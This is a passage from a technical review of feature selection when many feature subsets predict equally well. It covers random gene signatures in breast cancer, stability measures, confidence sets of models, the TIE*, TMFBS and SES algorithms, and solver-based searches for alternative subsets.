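As studies get larger, a method's predictions can therefore stabilize long before its choice of genes does. That choice may never stabilize if some subsets predict exactly equally well, as the sets of five noisy measurements did.

### Random genes also predict survival

Something similar seems to happen in breast cancer, where even genes picked at random usually have a statistical association with survival. Among 295 patients of the Netherlands Cancer Institute, over 90% of random sets of more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival at the 5% level. A set of genes from research on laughter after meals and another from research on socially defeated mice were also significantly associated with it. Of 47 published breast-cancer signatures, 28 did not predict survival significantly better than random sets of the same size,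 and 11 did worse than the median random set.

Much of this association comes from how fast the tumour's cells divide. Researchers often use PCNA, a protein that helps cells copy their DNA, as a marker of cell division. One index of cell division is the median activity of the 1% of genes that rise and fall most closely with PCNA across healthy tissues. In the same 295 patients, 58% of the measured genes correlated with this index. Adjusting the gene data for the index removed nearly all the association between survival and both the random and the published signatures, though a few signatures kept a strong association. Dropping the known cell-division genes from a signature is not enough to remove the effect, because many other genes also track cell division.

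Finding that a set of "stem-cell genes" predicts survival is little evidence that stem cells drive the disease, because almost any large set of genes would predict it too. The appropriate comparison is with random sets of equal size.

A significant association shows only that a predictor is probably better than nothing, so these results don't show that random sets are near-optimal. With 295 cases, a correlation of 0.12 is significant at the 5% level but accounts for only 1.4% of the variance. Comparing the published signatures with random sets is more informative about the signatures because it concerns the strength of the association, but it doesn't measure how far either falls short of the best achievable prediction.

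### What selection stability measures

Analysts often check a selection method by running it on many resamples of the data and measuring how similar the selected subsets are. The result depends on the similarity measure. Ein-Dor and colleagues' bootstrapped lists shared 12.2 of 70 genes, or 17%, but their Jaccard index, which is the number of shared genes divided by the number that appear in either list, is 0.10.

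Neither number allows for the overlap that chance would produce. Two random subsets of k features from n share k²/n on average. If two selected subsets share r features, the Kuncheva index is

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n),

which is 1 for identical subsets and averages 0 for random ones. It is 0.16 for the bootstrapped gene lists and 0.48 for those from heavily overlapping groups of patients.

A low stability score can mean that a method is responding to noise, or that it returns different correct answers on different runs. The task with ten features and an exact copy of each has 1,024 Markov boundaries. A method that picks one feature from each pair at random always returns one of these boundaries, so its answer is always correct. But two runs share only five features on average, the same as two random choices of ten features from the twenty, so the Kuncheva index averages 0.

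Conversely, a method can have a perfect stability score and still mislead. A method that always returns the first ten columns of the table scores perfectly, whatever the target. Another that always selects the original over the copy returns the same correct subset every time, but its output doesn't show that 1,023 other subsets would predict equally well.

Stability scores alone are therefore not enough to judge whether a selection is trustworthy. Repeating the analysis with more cases helps, since disagreement due to noise should fade while any due to exact ties should remain. Comparing the predictions, as Kim did, also helps, though two models can make nearly the same predictions using different information.

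### Reporting every subset that the data allow

When several subsets remain plausible given the data, an analyst can report all of them. Cox and Battey (2017) proposed this in *Large numbers of explanatory variables, a semi-descriptive analysis* as an alternative to the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero and returns a single model. Their proposal leads to a confidence set of models. "Model" here means a choice of variables for a regression, so the set is a collection of feature subsets, not a Rashomon set.

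Battey, García Rasines and Tang (2025), in *Post-reduction inference for confidence sets of models*, describe the basic construction, and note that Ferrari and Yang had used the same definition for problems with few variables. The analyst fits a regression with all n features, then fits one with each small subset and tests whether leaving out the other features makes the fit worse than chance would explain. For a linear regression with N cases and a subset of size k, the test statistic is

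F = [(RSS_subset − RSS_all) / (n − k)] / [RSS_all / (N − n − 1)],

where RSS is the residual sum of squares. The confidence set consists of every subset that the test does not reject. If the test's significance level is 1%, and one of the subsets tried contains exactly the features with non-zero coefficients, that subset will be in the confidence set in about 99% of repeated studies.

*Cox reduction and confidence sets of models* (Lewis and Battey, 2023) gives a small simulated example with 100 cases and 25 features. The target is X1 + X2 plus noise with a variance of 1. A third feature, X3, does not affect the target, but X1, X2 and X3 all have pairwise correlations of 0.99. The lasso selected only X2. Among the subsets of these three features, a test at the 1% level retained {X2}, {X1, X2}, {X2, X3} and {X1, X2, X3}. These include the correct subset, {X1, X2}, but the data do not distinguish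 it from the other three.

With more cases, the data could distinguish {X2} from subsets that include X1. X2 replaces X1 almost perfectly, so leaving out X1 raises the unexplained variance only from 1 to about 1.02. The test would need roughly 1,000 cases to reject {X2} even half the time, and an analyst who only wants good predictions has little reason to collect that many.

A confidence set therefore differs from a collection of near-optimal subsets, because it excludes any subset with a detectable shortfall, however small. It may include subsets that predict much worse than the best when the study is small, and will exclude subsets that are only trivially worse when the study is large. With 100 cases from the example of the twenty noisy measurements, the test would almost certainly reject every subset of five, even though each explains over 90% of the variance. A confidence set limited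 to subsets of that size would then be empty, which is the correct result because no five features contain all the information.

### When features outnumber cases

Genetic studies often have thousands of features but only a hundred or so participants, too few to fit a regression on all the features. Cox and Battey therefore first reduce the features to about 20. *HCmodelSets* (Hoeltgebaum and Battey, 2019) describes software that does this by arranging, say, 1,000 features in a 10 × 10 × 10 cube and fitting a regression to each line of ten. Each feature appears in three regressions, alongside different features each time, and is kept if it is among the two most significant in at least two of them. After further rounds, the software tests each small subset of the remaining features against the regression that uses all of those features.

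Using the same cases to reduce the number of features and to test the remaining subsets biases the tests. The surviving features were chosen because they fit those cases well, so the true subset looks poor in comparison. Hoeltgebaum and Battey simulated 100 cases with 1,000 features, of which one affected the target and another correlated with it at 0.9. The confidence set should have contained the true subset 99% of the time, but contained it only 57% of the time. When they used 70 cases for the reduction and the other 30 for the tests, this rose to 98%, but the set also contained 16 other subsets on average instead of 6. In a harder simulation, with five true features and weaker effects, the split-sample set contained 418 other subsets on average. Battey and colleagues have since developed tests that avoid comparing a subset with a larger model chosen from the same data, so every case can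 be used in both steps.

Cox and Battey's main example concerns osteoarthritis. The data, described in Battey's *Large numbers of explanatory variables* (2019), covered 105 people with the disease, 24 without it and about 50,000 genetic variables. Many small subsets fitted well. One variable appeared in 96% of them and a second in 94%. Battey and colleagues point out that a third appeared in 78% of the subsets that lacked the second. Only 1% of all the subsets contained neither the second nor the third. This pattern suggests that the third variable can often substitute for the second, which a single selected subset could not have revealed. Battey warns that for yes-or-no outcomes the procedure misses some of the subsets that fit well. With so few people and so many variables, many small combinations separate patients from controls perfectly by chance. Battey thinks statistics alone cannot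 settle which of the well-fitting subsets to choose, and that researchers need new data or knowledge of the subject.

Confidence sets can also be too long to read. *Inference in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2021) reports one with 34,555 subsets. Requiring the estimated coefficients to agree with separately calculated confidence intervals reduced it to 773.

An analyst can summarise a list of acceptable subsets by counting how often each feature appears. *Ranking the importance of genetic factors by variable selection confidence sets* (2015) uses these counts to rank genetic variants by importance. But the counts depend on which subsets the analyst tests. Adding a useless feature to an acceptable subset usually leaves it acceptable, so if the analyst tests subsets of every size, a useless feature will appear in about half of those retained. If a useful feature has an exact copy, each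 appears in about two-thirds of them, although the task requires one of the two. The analyst can exclude most useless features by counting only the minimal subsets, which the test would reject if any feature were removed. The feature and its copy then each appear in half of the subsets, and the analyst can see that each can replace the other only by also counting how often they appear together.

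## Finding every equivalent subset with statistical tests

Building a confidence set of models means testing small feature subsets one by one, which is practical for about 20 features but not for hundreds. TIE*, TMFBS and SES avoid most of this work by finding one Markov boundary and then searching for others that could replace it. Their output describes the prediction task, not any one trained model or the causes of the target.

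### Removing features and searching again

TIE* needs two components from the analyst: a base method that finds a single Markov boundary, and a test of whether another set is equivalent to it. Because both can vary, Statnikov and colleagues describe TIE* as a family of algorithms. The steps are:

1. Run the base method on all the features to get a first boundary, M.
2. Remove one or more of the features in M from the data.
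3. Run the base method on the features that remain.
4. Test whether the new set is equivalent to M. If it is, it is also a boundary for the full data.
5. Repeat, each time removing features that belong to a boundary already found, until no untried removal could lead to a new one.

The fourth step is necessary because the base method returns the best set it can find among the remaining features, even if the removed features held information about the target that the remaining ones lack.

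For example, let A, B and C be independent features, let A′ be an exact copy of A and B′ an exact copy of B, and let T = 3A + 2B + C plus noise. If the base method picks the original whenever both the original and its copy are available, TIE* makes seven runs:

| Features removed | Set found | Equivalent to {A, B, C}? |
|---|---|---|
| none | {A, B, C} | (first boundary) |
| A | {A′, B, C} | yes |
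| B | {A, B′, C} | yes |
| C | {A, B} | no |
| A and B | {A′, B′, C} | yes |
| A and A′ | {B, C} | no |
| B and B′ | {A, C} | no |

The runs find all four boundaries. The three failures also rule out other removals, because if removing C loses information, so does removing C along with anything else. TIE* can therefore skip every larger removal that contains C, both A and A′, or both B and B′. It also does not need to remove A′ while A is available, since the base method would return a set it had already found. So it needs seven of the 32 possible removals.

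TIE* finds every boundary if both components work perfectly. Suppose it has not yet found a boundary M*. Every boundary it has found contains some feature outside M*, because otherwise that boundary would be a smaller blanket inside M*, and M* would not be minimal. Removing that feature leaves M* intact, so the next run must again find a boundary. This boundary is either M* or another set with a feature outside M*, which TIE* can remove in turn. Since the number of features is finite, TIE* must eventually find M*.

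A simpler method removes the whole first boundary and searches again. In the example, this leaves only A′ and B′, so the method misses the other three boundaries, which all need C. Statnikov and Aliferis observed the same failure in simulated data with 72 boundaries. TIE* found all 72, whether the data had 30 features or 1,000. The simpler method found only one, because every other boundary shared a feature with it.

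Statnikov and Aliferis also ran TIE* on artificial data that closely imitated real measurements of gene activity, with between 300 and 30,000 cases. The number of sets with the highest predictive accuracy fell as the number of cases grew, but levelled off. From 4,500 cases onwards it stayed between 160 and 644, or between 53 and 279 after they excluded sets that contained another set. They concluded that some of the multiplicity comes from small samples and some from redundancy among the genes. The levelling off supports this for the artificial data, but they judged the sets by predictive accuracy, and subsets that contain different information can be equally accurate.

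On real data, they looked for gene sets in six cancer datasets and tested each set on patients whose data came from another laboratory or another type of microarray. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In five of the six datasets, the sets from TIE* had the highest average AUC or were statistically indistinguishable from the highest. In the sixth, their average was less than 0.009 below the highest. The comparison covered only TIE* and eight other methods, so it can't show how close these sets came to the best achievable accuracy.

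### Backtracking instead of restarting

TIE* reruns the base method from scratch after every removal. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* (Borboudakis and Tsamardinos, 2021) presents TMFBS, an algorithm that avoids much of this repetition. It builds on forward–backward selection, which repeatedly tests whether each unused feature is informative given those already selected, and adds the one with the lowest p-value. When no informative feature remains, a backward phase drops any selected feature that later additions have made unnecessary.

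Ordinary forward selection follows only its top candidate, while TMFBS also goes back and tries the others. A naive version of this search would reach the same sets repeatedly, since ten features can be selected in 3,628,800 different orders. Once TMFBS has explored everything that follows from selecting a candidate, it ignores that candidate while trying the remaining ones at that point, so no set comes up twice.

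In the five-feature example, TMFBS starts with the candidates A, A′, B, B′ and C, in that order. It selects A, B and C, which form its first boundary. It then returns to {A}, sets B aside and finds {A, B′, C}. With B and B′ both set aside, it can only reach {A, C}, which fails the equivalence test. It returns to the start, sets A aside and finds {A′, B, C} and {A′, B′, C}. With A and A′ both set aside, it reaches {B, C}, which also fails, and the search ends.

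Three pruning rules shorten the search without losing solutions:

- If a candidate leads to no solution, TMFBS skips the remaining candidates at that point, because they would have even fewer features to work with. This is why it never tries starting with C.
- If the search has already failed with certain features set aside, TMFBS does not search again with those features and others set aside. After failing without B and B′ in the branch that began with A, it does not repeat the attempt in the branch that began with A′.
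- If a candidate leads to solutions but the backward phase has dropped it from all of them, it was superfluous. The remaining candidates would only lead to the same solutions, so TMFBS skips them.

A scan tests every available unused feature once. In this example, TMFBS needs 14 scans and TIE* needs 25 with the same forward selection. On the 11 real datasets that Borboudakis and Tsamardinos used, TIE* performed about 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tests as TMFBS. When they reduced the amount of data and the number of solutions rose, TIE* typically performed 10 to 100 times as many.

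TMFBS provably returns every equivalent boundary, and nothing else, if the base method finds a boundary in any dataset, even one from which features are missing, and the equivalence test never makes a mistake. TIE* has essentially the same guarantee.

Forward selection violates the first assumption when features are informative only in combination. In the earlier example, where T = X3 and X3 = X1 xor X2, it finds {X3} but misses the other boundary, {X1, X2}, however much data there is.

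Even a perfect algorithm may have too many boundaries to list. If each feature in a boundary of 30 has one copy, there are more than a billion equivalent boundaries. In practice, an analyst has to limit the number of solutions or the number of sets the program may try.

### Swapping one feature for another

SES ("statistically equivalent signatures") is a faster heuristic. *Feature Selection with the R Package MXM* (Lagani, Athineou and colleagues, 2016) describes how it builds a single selection and notes possible substitutes along the way. When a few selected features make a feature X uninformative, SES checks whether X could replace one of them, say Y, before dropping X. If Y is uninformative once X takes its place in the group, SES puts X on Y's list of substitutes. The analyst can then form a solution by choosing one feature from each list.

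Lagani and colleagues showed this on 1,000 simulated cases with 300 features. The target depended on three of the features, one of which had one copy and another two copies. In 0.12 seconds, SES returned lists of two, one and three features. Taking one feature from each list gives the correct six solutions.

SES is fast partly because it considers only one-for-one swaps, so it cannot record that {X1, X2} can replace {X3}. It also never tests the combinations as whole sets. Two substitutions that each lose little information could together lose a noticeable amount, and the number of untested combinations multiplies with each additional list of substitutes.

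The number of solutions SES finds on real data can be very unstable. Lagani and colleagues used one dataset that describes 322 chemicals by 6,652 molecular properties, with toxicity as the target. They split it randomly in half 500 times and ran SES on one half each time. The number of solutions ranged from 1 to 292,032, depending on which chemicals were in that half. The solutions from any one split usually predicted about equally well on the other half. In this dataset and two others, the standard deviation of their performance was typically well below 5% of the mean, though it grew with the number of solutions.

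### Why unequal subsets pass the test

The direct test of information equivalence fits a regression with the features of both sets, then checks whether leaving out either set worsens the fit by more than chance would explain. If not, the test treats the sets as equivalent. The result depends on the type of regression, so a linear one will miss information that only a non-linear model could use.

A bigger problem is that sets count as equivalent whenever the test fails to detect a difference. Suppose one set contains a feature that explains 1% of the variance the other set leaves unexplained. A test of that feature at the 5% level will detect the difference about 17% of the time with 100 cases and about 89% of the time with 1,000. But the test has to consider all of the set's additional features together, and if the useful one comes with 19 useless ones, the detection rate with 1,000 cases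 falls to about 40%.

An analyst can instead test whether models trained on the two sets perform equally well, or make the same predictions. This doesn't require a model with both sets of features, so it works with fewer cases, though sets that pass may still contain different information. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos recommend using both kinds of test, in this order:

1. Tune the base method carefully, so that the first solution is as close as possible to a true boundary.
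2. Compare the performance or the predictions of the two models, and discard sets that clearly differ.
3. Apply the test of information equivalence to the sets that remain.

Borboudakis and Tsamardinos also recommend a relatively high significance level in all the tests, because a low level makes it easier for unequal sets to pass as equivalent. In most research, a low level is the cautious choice because it makes a false discovery less likely, but here the false discovery would be treating unequal sets as equivalent. In informal trials, they found that without these precautions the number of non-equivalent solutions was often extremely high.

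Tuning matters because every later set is compared with the first. If the first set lacks a useful feature, a true boundary contains more information than that set, and an accurate test will reject the boundary as not equivalent.

Even with these precautions, feature sets count as equivalent unless a test detects a difference. An analyst could instead accept a set only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in performance lay within a stated tolerance. Small studies would then return few solutions instead of many. This would establish that the sets perform similarly, but not that they carry equal information.

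### How many solutions real datasets have

Borboudakis and Tsamardinos applied their procedure, TMFBS, to 11 datasets with between 1,994 and 60,021 cases and between 46 and 970 features. It found only one solution in seven of them, and 1, 2, 12 and 19 additional solutions in the other four. TIE* found the same solutions, plus one more in a single dataset.

They then compared each of the 34 additional solutions with the first on test data, and 28 passed a test of equal performance at the 5% level. If all 34 were equivalent, about two should have failed by chance, so the six failures suggest that some were not exact ties. However, the 34 results are not independent, because the solutions overlap heavily. Even the solutions that failed differed from the first by less than 0.1% in performance.

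The largest gap was between solutions that passed. In a dataset on violent crime in American communities, the three solutions explained between 58.3% and 59.0% of the variance. The test set had only about 400 communities, too few to detect a gap that size. In a dataset of CT scans with roughly 10,000 test images, 3 of the 19 additional solutions failed even though all of them explained 83.4% of the variance. Whether a solution passed therefore depended on the size of the test set as well as on how well it predicted. The CT images came from only 97 patients, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of images from different patients would.

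Borboudakis and Tsamardinos repeated the analysis on six of the datasets, using between 10% and 90% of the training data. The number of solutions generally fell as the data increased. They had to stop each run at 1,000 solutions because the number often reached millions when there were few cases. A long list of "equivalent" subsets from a small study therefore mostly reflects having too little data to distinguish good subsets from slightly worse ones.

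Borboudakis and Tsamardinos see the few solutions that remain in large datasets as important evidence that multiple solutions exist in practice. But seven datasets had only one solution, which fits Strobl and Visweswaran's view that exact ties are uncommon and that small samples produce many of the apparent ones. The experiments can't settle the disagreement because all the tests were based on linear or logistic regression and could have missed substitutes with a non-linear relationship to the target.

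### Displaying many solutions in one graph

A list of hundreds of solutions is hard to read, even if they differ in only a few features. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos therefore combine the solutions into a graph that runs from a start point to an end point. Each node in between contains one or more groups of features. To read off a solution, you follow any path from start to end and take one group from each node. The four boundaries in the five-feature example need only three nodes:

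start → C → A or A′ → B or B′ → end

The program starts with a graph that has a separate path for each solution. It merges features that several paths share, working first from the start and then from the end. It then combines nodes that have the same neighbours into "either-or" nodes. Unlike SES's lists, the graph can branch, so it can show that a substitution works only alongside certain other features, or that two features together replace one.

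For the CT scans, the graph represents 20 solutions with 15 nodes. The first node contains 212 features that appear in every solution, so the solutions are variations on one large set. For violent crime, the first node contains five features, and the graph shows that features 11 and 73 can replace each other in every solution. Features in the first node may be indispensable, but that depends on how complete the search was and whether the tests were right.

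A feature that appears in more of the solutions doesn't necessarily have more causal importance. Statnikov and Aliferis suggest that genes that appear in more solutions may lie closer to the biological pathways around a disease, and that frequency could be a useful rule of thumb in exploratory work, but they warn that this pattern doesn't hold for all distributions. In the five-feature example, A has the largest effect on T but appears in only half of the boundaries.

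### Do boundaries make good predictors?

With unlimited data, a model can predict as accurately from a Markov boundary as from the full set of features, because both contain the same information about the target. Using only the boundary can improve accuracy only when data is limited. To measure this gain, Wan and colleagues generated 3,450 artificial tasks from random causal graphs, so that they knew the boundary in every task. Each task had 1,000 cases and between 40 and 1,000 features.

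Training on the known boundary often reduced test error considerably. The median reduction was 35% for ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients, and 24% for a neural network. It was 18% for TabICL and 12% for TabPFN, two neural networks pre-trained on millions of artificial tables. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, improved by only 4%, and the lasso by 2%. Those two methods already select features during training, so they have less to gain.

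Wan and colleagues derive the exact gain for ordinary linear regression. If the data are normally distributed, estimating the coefficients of p features from N training cases with noise variance σ² adds σ²p/(N − p − 1) to the expected squared error. With N = 1,000, the added error is 0.25σ² for all 200 features and 0.02σ² for a boundary of 20.

In practice an analyst has to estimate the boundary. Wan and colleagues tried three standard methods that each return a single boundary. In most tasks, GES did worse than using all the features, and it became too slow at 100 features. The table gives results for the other two, Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB. The last three columns show how often a model trained on the estimated boundary had a lower error than one trained on all the features.

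| Model | Median error reduction, known boundary | Grow-Shrink, 100 features | Grow-Shrink, 200 features | HITON-MB, 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% | 35% | 99% | 58% |
| XGBoost | 4% | 44% | 78% | 56% |
| TabPFN | 12% | 39% | 37% | 1% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that estimated boundaries rarely beat the full set of features. This holds for most of their comparisons, but ridge regression and XGBoost with 200 features are clear exceptions. Neither Grow-Shrink nor HITON-MB could handle more than about 200 features within the computing budget, and knowing the true boundary helped most in tasks with more features than that.

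The estimated boundaries did poorly mainly because they left out useful features. With 200 features, HITON-MB found on average only 49% of the features in the true boundary, though 82% of those it selected belonged there. An unnecessary feature makes a model slightly noisier, an effect that shrinks as the data grow, but a missing one can remove information that no amount of data will restore. In every combination that Wan and colleagues report, leaving out a boundary feature reduced accuracy more than adding an unnecessary one.

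Methods that rely on significance tests will often drop weak features that would have improved the predictions. In linear regression, including a feature improves the expected accuracy if its true contribution to the explained variance exceeds about σ²/N, where σ² is the noise variance and N is the number of samples. But a test at the 5% level has a better than even chance of keeping the feature only if its contribution is at least about four times that threshold.

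SES is designed to find only the target's direct causes and direct effects. In a causal graph, the Markov boundary usually also includes the other direct causes of those effects. If the target is an infection and fever is one of its effects, a recent vaccination belongs to the boundary because it could also explain the fever. Lagani and colleagues consider direct causes and effects good enough in many applications. However, ridge regression and TabPFN both did substantially worse without the other causes, at least in the larger artificial tasks.

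Sets that only approximate the boundary can also work well. Wan and colleagues altered the known boundaries by adding and removing features, and many of the resulting sets still beat the full set. With TabPFN, they expected a set to beat the full set only if it contained at least roughly 80% of the boundary. Ridge regression was more sensitive than TabPFN to unnecessary features.

An analyst who only wants accurate predictions can therefore treat an estimated boundary as one candidate and compare it on held-out data with the full feature set and with a method such as the lasso. Searching for several boundaries is more useful when some features are expensive or hard to measure, because the analyst can then choose the boundary that is cheapest or easiest to measure. It can also keep a researcher from dismissing a feature just because the first boundary found contained its substitute.

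But these searches do not list every subset that predicts well. Each of Wan and colleagues' tasks has exactly one Markov boundary, so with error-free tests TIE* and TMFBS would return only that boundary. To find the other good subsets, an analyst has to search by predictive quality, with a stated tolerance and a minimum difference between subsets.

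## Finding alternative subsets with exact solvers

An analyst who searches by quality can use a solver to find either the best subset that differs enough from those already found, or every subset within a tolerance of the best. The first search can return a much worse subset, while the second can return subsets that are nearly the same. Suppose six features have scores of 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1, a subset contains three features, and its quality Q is the sum of their scores. If we name each feature by its score, the best subset is {9, 8, 7}, with a quality of 24. Three other subsets are within a tolerance of 5, {9, 8, 3}, {9, 8, 2} and {9, 7, 3}, and each shares two features with the best. The best subset that shares at most one feature with {9, 8, 7} is {9, 3, 2}, with a quality of only 14.

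### Writing "different enough" as a constraint

Bach considers several ways to combine quality and difference. A solver could maximise both, maximise one while requiring a minimum of the other, or look for any subset that meets a minimum for each. He chose to maximise quality while requiring a minimum difference. The analyst then doesn't have to pick a quality threshold in advance, but has to check afterwards whether the alternative is good enough.

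The solver's variables are the zeros and ones that mark the selected features, with s_j = 1 if the subset contains feature j. The difference between two subsets F and G is their Dice dissimilarity,

d(F, G) = 1 − 2|F ∩ G| / (|F| + |G|),

which is 0 for identical subsets and 1 for subsets with no feature in common. G counts as an alternative to F if d(F, G) ≥ τ. When both subsets have size k, this simplifies to

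|F ∩ G| ≤ (1 − τ)k.

With k = 5 and τ = 0.4, for example, two subsets may share at most three features. Since subsets share a whole number of features, only k values of τ above zero give different results, so an analyst who is unsure which to use can try them all. The number of shared features a threshold allows also depends on the dissimilarity measure. With k = 10 and a threshold of 0.5, the Dice measure allows five shared features, while the Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) allows six.

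Many exact solvers require the objective and constraints to be weighted sums of the variables. This requirement is easy to meet when one of the subsets is already fixed. To find an alternative to {9, 8, 7} that shares at most one feature with it, the analyst adds the constraint s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≤ 1.

When the solver has to choose both subsets, the overlap is the sum of the products s_j · s′_j, and a product of two variables is not a weighted sum. Bach uses a standard remedy, which replaces each product with a new yes-or-no variable t_j and three constraints:

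- t_j ≤ s_j
- t_j ≤ s′_j
- t_j ≥ s_j + s′_j − 1

If both subsets contain feature j, the last constraint forces t_j to be 1. If either subset lacks it, one of the other two constraints forces t_j to be 0. So t_j equals the product, and the overlap is the sum of the t_j.

These constraints do not depend on how the analyst measures quality. The analyst can also add others, such as a limit on the total cost of the measurements.

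### One subset at a time, or all at once

A sequential search finds the best subset, then the best alternative to it, then the best subset that is an alternative to both, and so on. A simultaneous search chooses all the subsets together, maximising either the sum of their qualities or the quality of the worst one. Bach compares the two searches on the six scores above, with k = 3, τ = 0.5 and two alternatives in addition to the original subset. With these settings, any two subsets may share at most one feature.

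| Search | Subsets | Qualities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | {9, 8, 7}, {9, 3, 2}, {8, 3, 1} | 24, 14, 12 | 50 |
| Simultaneous, one solution | {9, 8, 3}, {9, 7, 2}, {8, 7, 1} | 20, 18, 16 | 54 |
| Simultaneous, another solution | {9, 8, 1}, {9, 7, 2}, {8, 7, 3} | 18, 18, 18 | 54 |

The maximum total is 54. Three subsets of three have nine places to fill. Because each pair can share at most one feature, the subsets must use all six features, which contribute 30 to the total, and use three of them a second time. The total is highest when those three are 9, 8 and 7, which add another 24. The sequential search puts these three together in the first subset, so each later subset can reuse only one of them. The search therefore repeats 9, 8 and 3, which add only 20.

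Both simultaneous solutions maximise the sum, but only the one with three equal qualities also maximises the quality of the worst subset. To maximise the worst quality, the analyst adds a variable Q_min, requires it to be no larger than the quality of any subset, and tells the solver to maximise it. However, improving a subset that is not the worst does not increase Q_min. In Bach's example with scores of 11, 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1 and one alternative, qualities of 25 and 22 therefore count as no better than 22 and 22.

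The right choice depends on what the subsets are for. If a laboratory wants its best test and a fallback, a sequential search is appropriate, because it never reduces the quality of the first subset to improve the others. If several teams need subsets of similar quality, maximising the quality of the worst subset makes more sense.

Simultaneous search requires solving a much larger problem. With 100 features and five alternatives, a sequential search solves six problems of 100 variables each, and the last has only five overlap constraints. A simultaneous search solves a single problem with 600 selection variables, 1,500 variables for the products and more than 4,500 constraints. The analyst must also choose the number of alternatives beforehand, whereas a sequential search can stop when the quality drops too far. In Bach's experiments, simultaneous search was slower and rarely improved the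 average quality.

Sometimes no further alternative exists. In the example, a sequential search would find one more subset, {7, 2, 1}, and then the solver would prove that there are no others. No choice of subsets could give more than four in total. Two subsets can share at most one feature, so each feature fits into at most two subsets, and six features can fill only four subsets of three.

### Which quality measures a solver can maximise

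Summed single-feature scores are the easiest measure for a solver because the sum is already linear, but they ignore how the features in a subset relate to one another. This matters in the task from the previous section, where A, B and C are independent, A′ and B′ are exact copies of A and B, and T = 3A + 2B + C plus noise. If A, B, C and the noise each have variance 1, and each feature's score is its squared correlation with T, the scores are 0.60 for A and A′, 0.27 for B and B′, and 0.07 for C.

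There are ten subsets of three features. Swapping a feature for its copy changes none of the numbers, so one example of each kind is enough:

| Subset | Number of this kind | Summed score | mRMR | Variance of T explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, A′, B} | 2 | 1.47 | 0.16 | 86.7% |
| {A, A′, C} | 1 | 1.27 | 0.09 | 66.7% |
| {A, B, B′} | 2 | 1.13 | 0.04 | 86.7% |
| {A, B, C} | 4 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 93.3% |
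| {B, B′, C} | 1 | 0.60 | −0.13 | 33.3% |

The four Markov boundaries explain the most variance but tie for sixth place on the summed score. A solver that maximises this score would correctly prove that {A, A′, B} is optimal by that measure, even though one of the three features adds nothing once the model has the other two.

mRMR avoids this mistake because it subtracts the dependence among the selected features. For subsets of a fixed size k, it is

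Q = (1/k) Σ q_j s_j − (1/(k(k − 1))) Σ r_ij s_i s_j,

where q_j is the dependence between feature j and the target, r_ij is the dependence between features i and j, and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. In the table, both are squared correlations.

The products s_i · s_j again need a linear form. Bach uses one new variable z_j for each feature, which is more compact than one for each pair. A constraint forces z_j to be at least the summed dependence between feature j and the other selected features if the subset contains j, and at least zero otherwise. Because the objective subtracts the z_j, the solver makes each one as small as the constraints allow, which gives the correct value. For 100 features, this takes 100 extra variables instead of 4,950.

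Another filter, FCBF, handles redundancy with constraints. In Bach's version, a subset may not contain two features that depend on each other at least as strongly as one of them depends on the target. This rules out selecting A and A′ together, but a dataset with many correlated features may have no permitted subset of size k.

Like summed scores and mRMR, FCBF still misses features that are informative only in combination.

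An analyst can also use importance scores from a trained model as the q_j, as Bach does with a decision tree. He cautions that such scores measure each feature in the presence of others, while the sum treats the features as independent. This can be a serious problem when searching for alternatives, because a tree trained on a feature and its exact copy may split only on the original and give the copy a score of zero. That score is correct for that tree, but a solver that maximises the sum would have no reason to select the copy, even though it is a perfect substitute.

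Measured accuracy is harder to optimise, because it usually has no formula that a solver could use. Ruggieri (2019) defines the best subset as the one whose decision tree has the lowest estimated error, and notes that researchers typically use heuristic searches because a complete search is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size.

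### How hard the search for alternatives is

Bach proves that searching for several subsets simultaneously is NP-hard when the goal is to maximise the worst subset's quality, even if quality is just the sum of feature scores. The proof uses the fact that this search includes a well-known scheduling problem as a special case, in which tasks of different lengths are divided among several processors to make the longest total running time as short as possible. Dividing features among subsets to make the lowest total score as high as possible is equally hard. The result holds whether or not the subsets may overlap.

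Maximising the summed quality is easy if the subsets cannot overlap. An algorithm can sort the n features by score and assign the best ones to subsets until all the subsets are full, which takes time proportional to n log n. For two subsets of three features from the six scores, every division totals 30. Maximising the worst quality requires finding the most even division, which is {9, 3, 2} and {8, 7, 1}, with qualities of 14 and 16. There are only ten divisions to check here, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

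Bach leaves open how hard it is to maximise summed quality when subsets may overlap partly.

With summed scores, the difficulty comes mainly from the size and number of the subsets, not the total number of features. If the analyst wants six subsets of five features, the 30 highest-scoring features always contain an optimal solution, even if the dataset has thousands. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 features, as in Breiman's example, but about 480 trillion ways to choose three such subsets together.

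These results concern the worst case. A solver may handle a particular dataset quickly, and researchers often have to try it to find out.

### Listing subsets by excluding those already found

A solver can use the same constraints to list every near-optimal subset. After it finds a subset F of size k, the analyst adds the constraint that the next subset contain at most k − 1 of F's features, which excludes F but no other subset of size k. The solver then returns the next-best subset, and the process repeats until quality falls below Q(best) − ε.

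With the six scores and a tolerance of 5, the solver returns subsets with qualities of 24, 20, 19 and 19, and then one with 18. Since 18 is the best quality that remains, the first four are provably all the subsets within the tolerance.

If subsets can have any size, the same constraint also excludes every larger subset that contains F, which is useful for an analyst who wants only minimal subsets. But the solver must search small subsets first, or it may return a subset with unnecessary features before the minimal one inside it.

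Some questions about near-optimal subsets can be answered without listing them. To check whether they all contain a certain feature, the analyst can forbid that feature and solve the problem once more. Without the feature that scores 9, the highest quality is 18, which is 6 below the best, so every subset within a tolerance of 5 must contain that feature. Without the feature that scores 8, the highest quality is 19, so a near-optimal subset can do without it. The analyst can also require both a minimum quality and a minimum difference from a given subset. If the solver has to find a subset with a quality of at least 19 that shares at most one feature with {9, 8, 7}, it will prove that none exists, which a heuristic cannot do.

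Excluding subsets one at a time becomes impractical when many subsets predict equally well. In the example of twenty noisy measurements, 15,504 subsets of five features tie, so listing them all would take more than 15,000 solver runs, each with one more constraint than the last.

### Listing minimal subsets with logic

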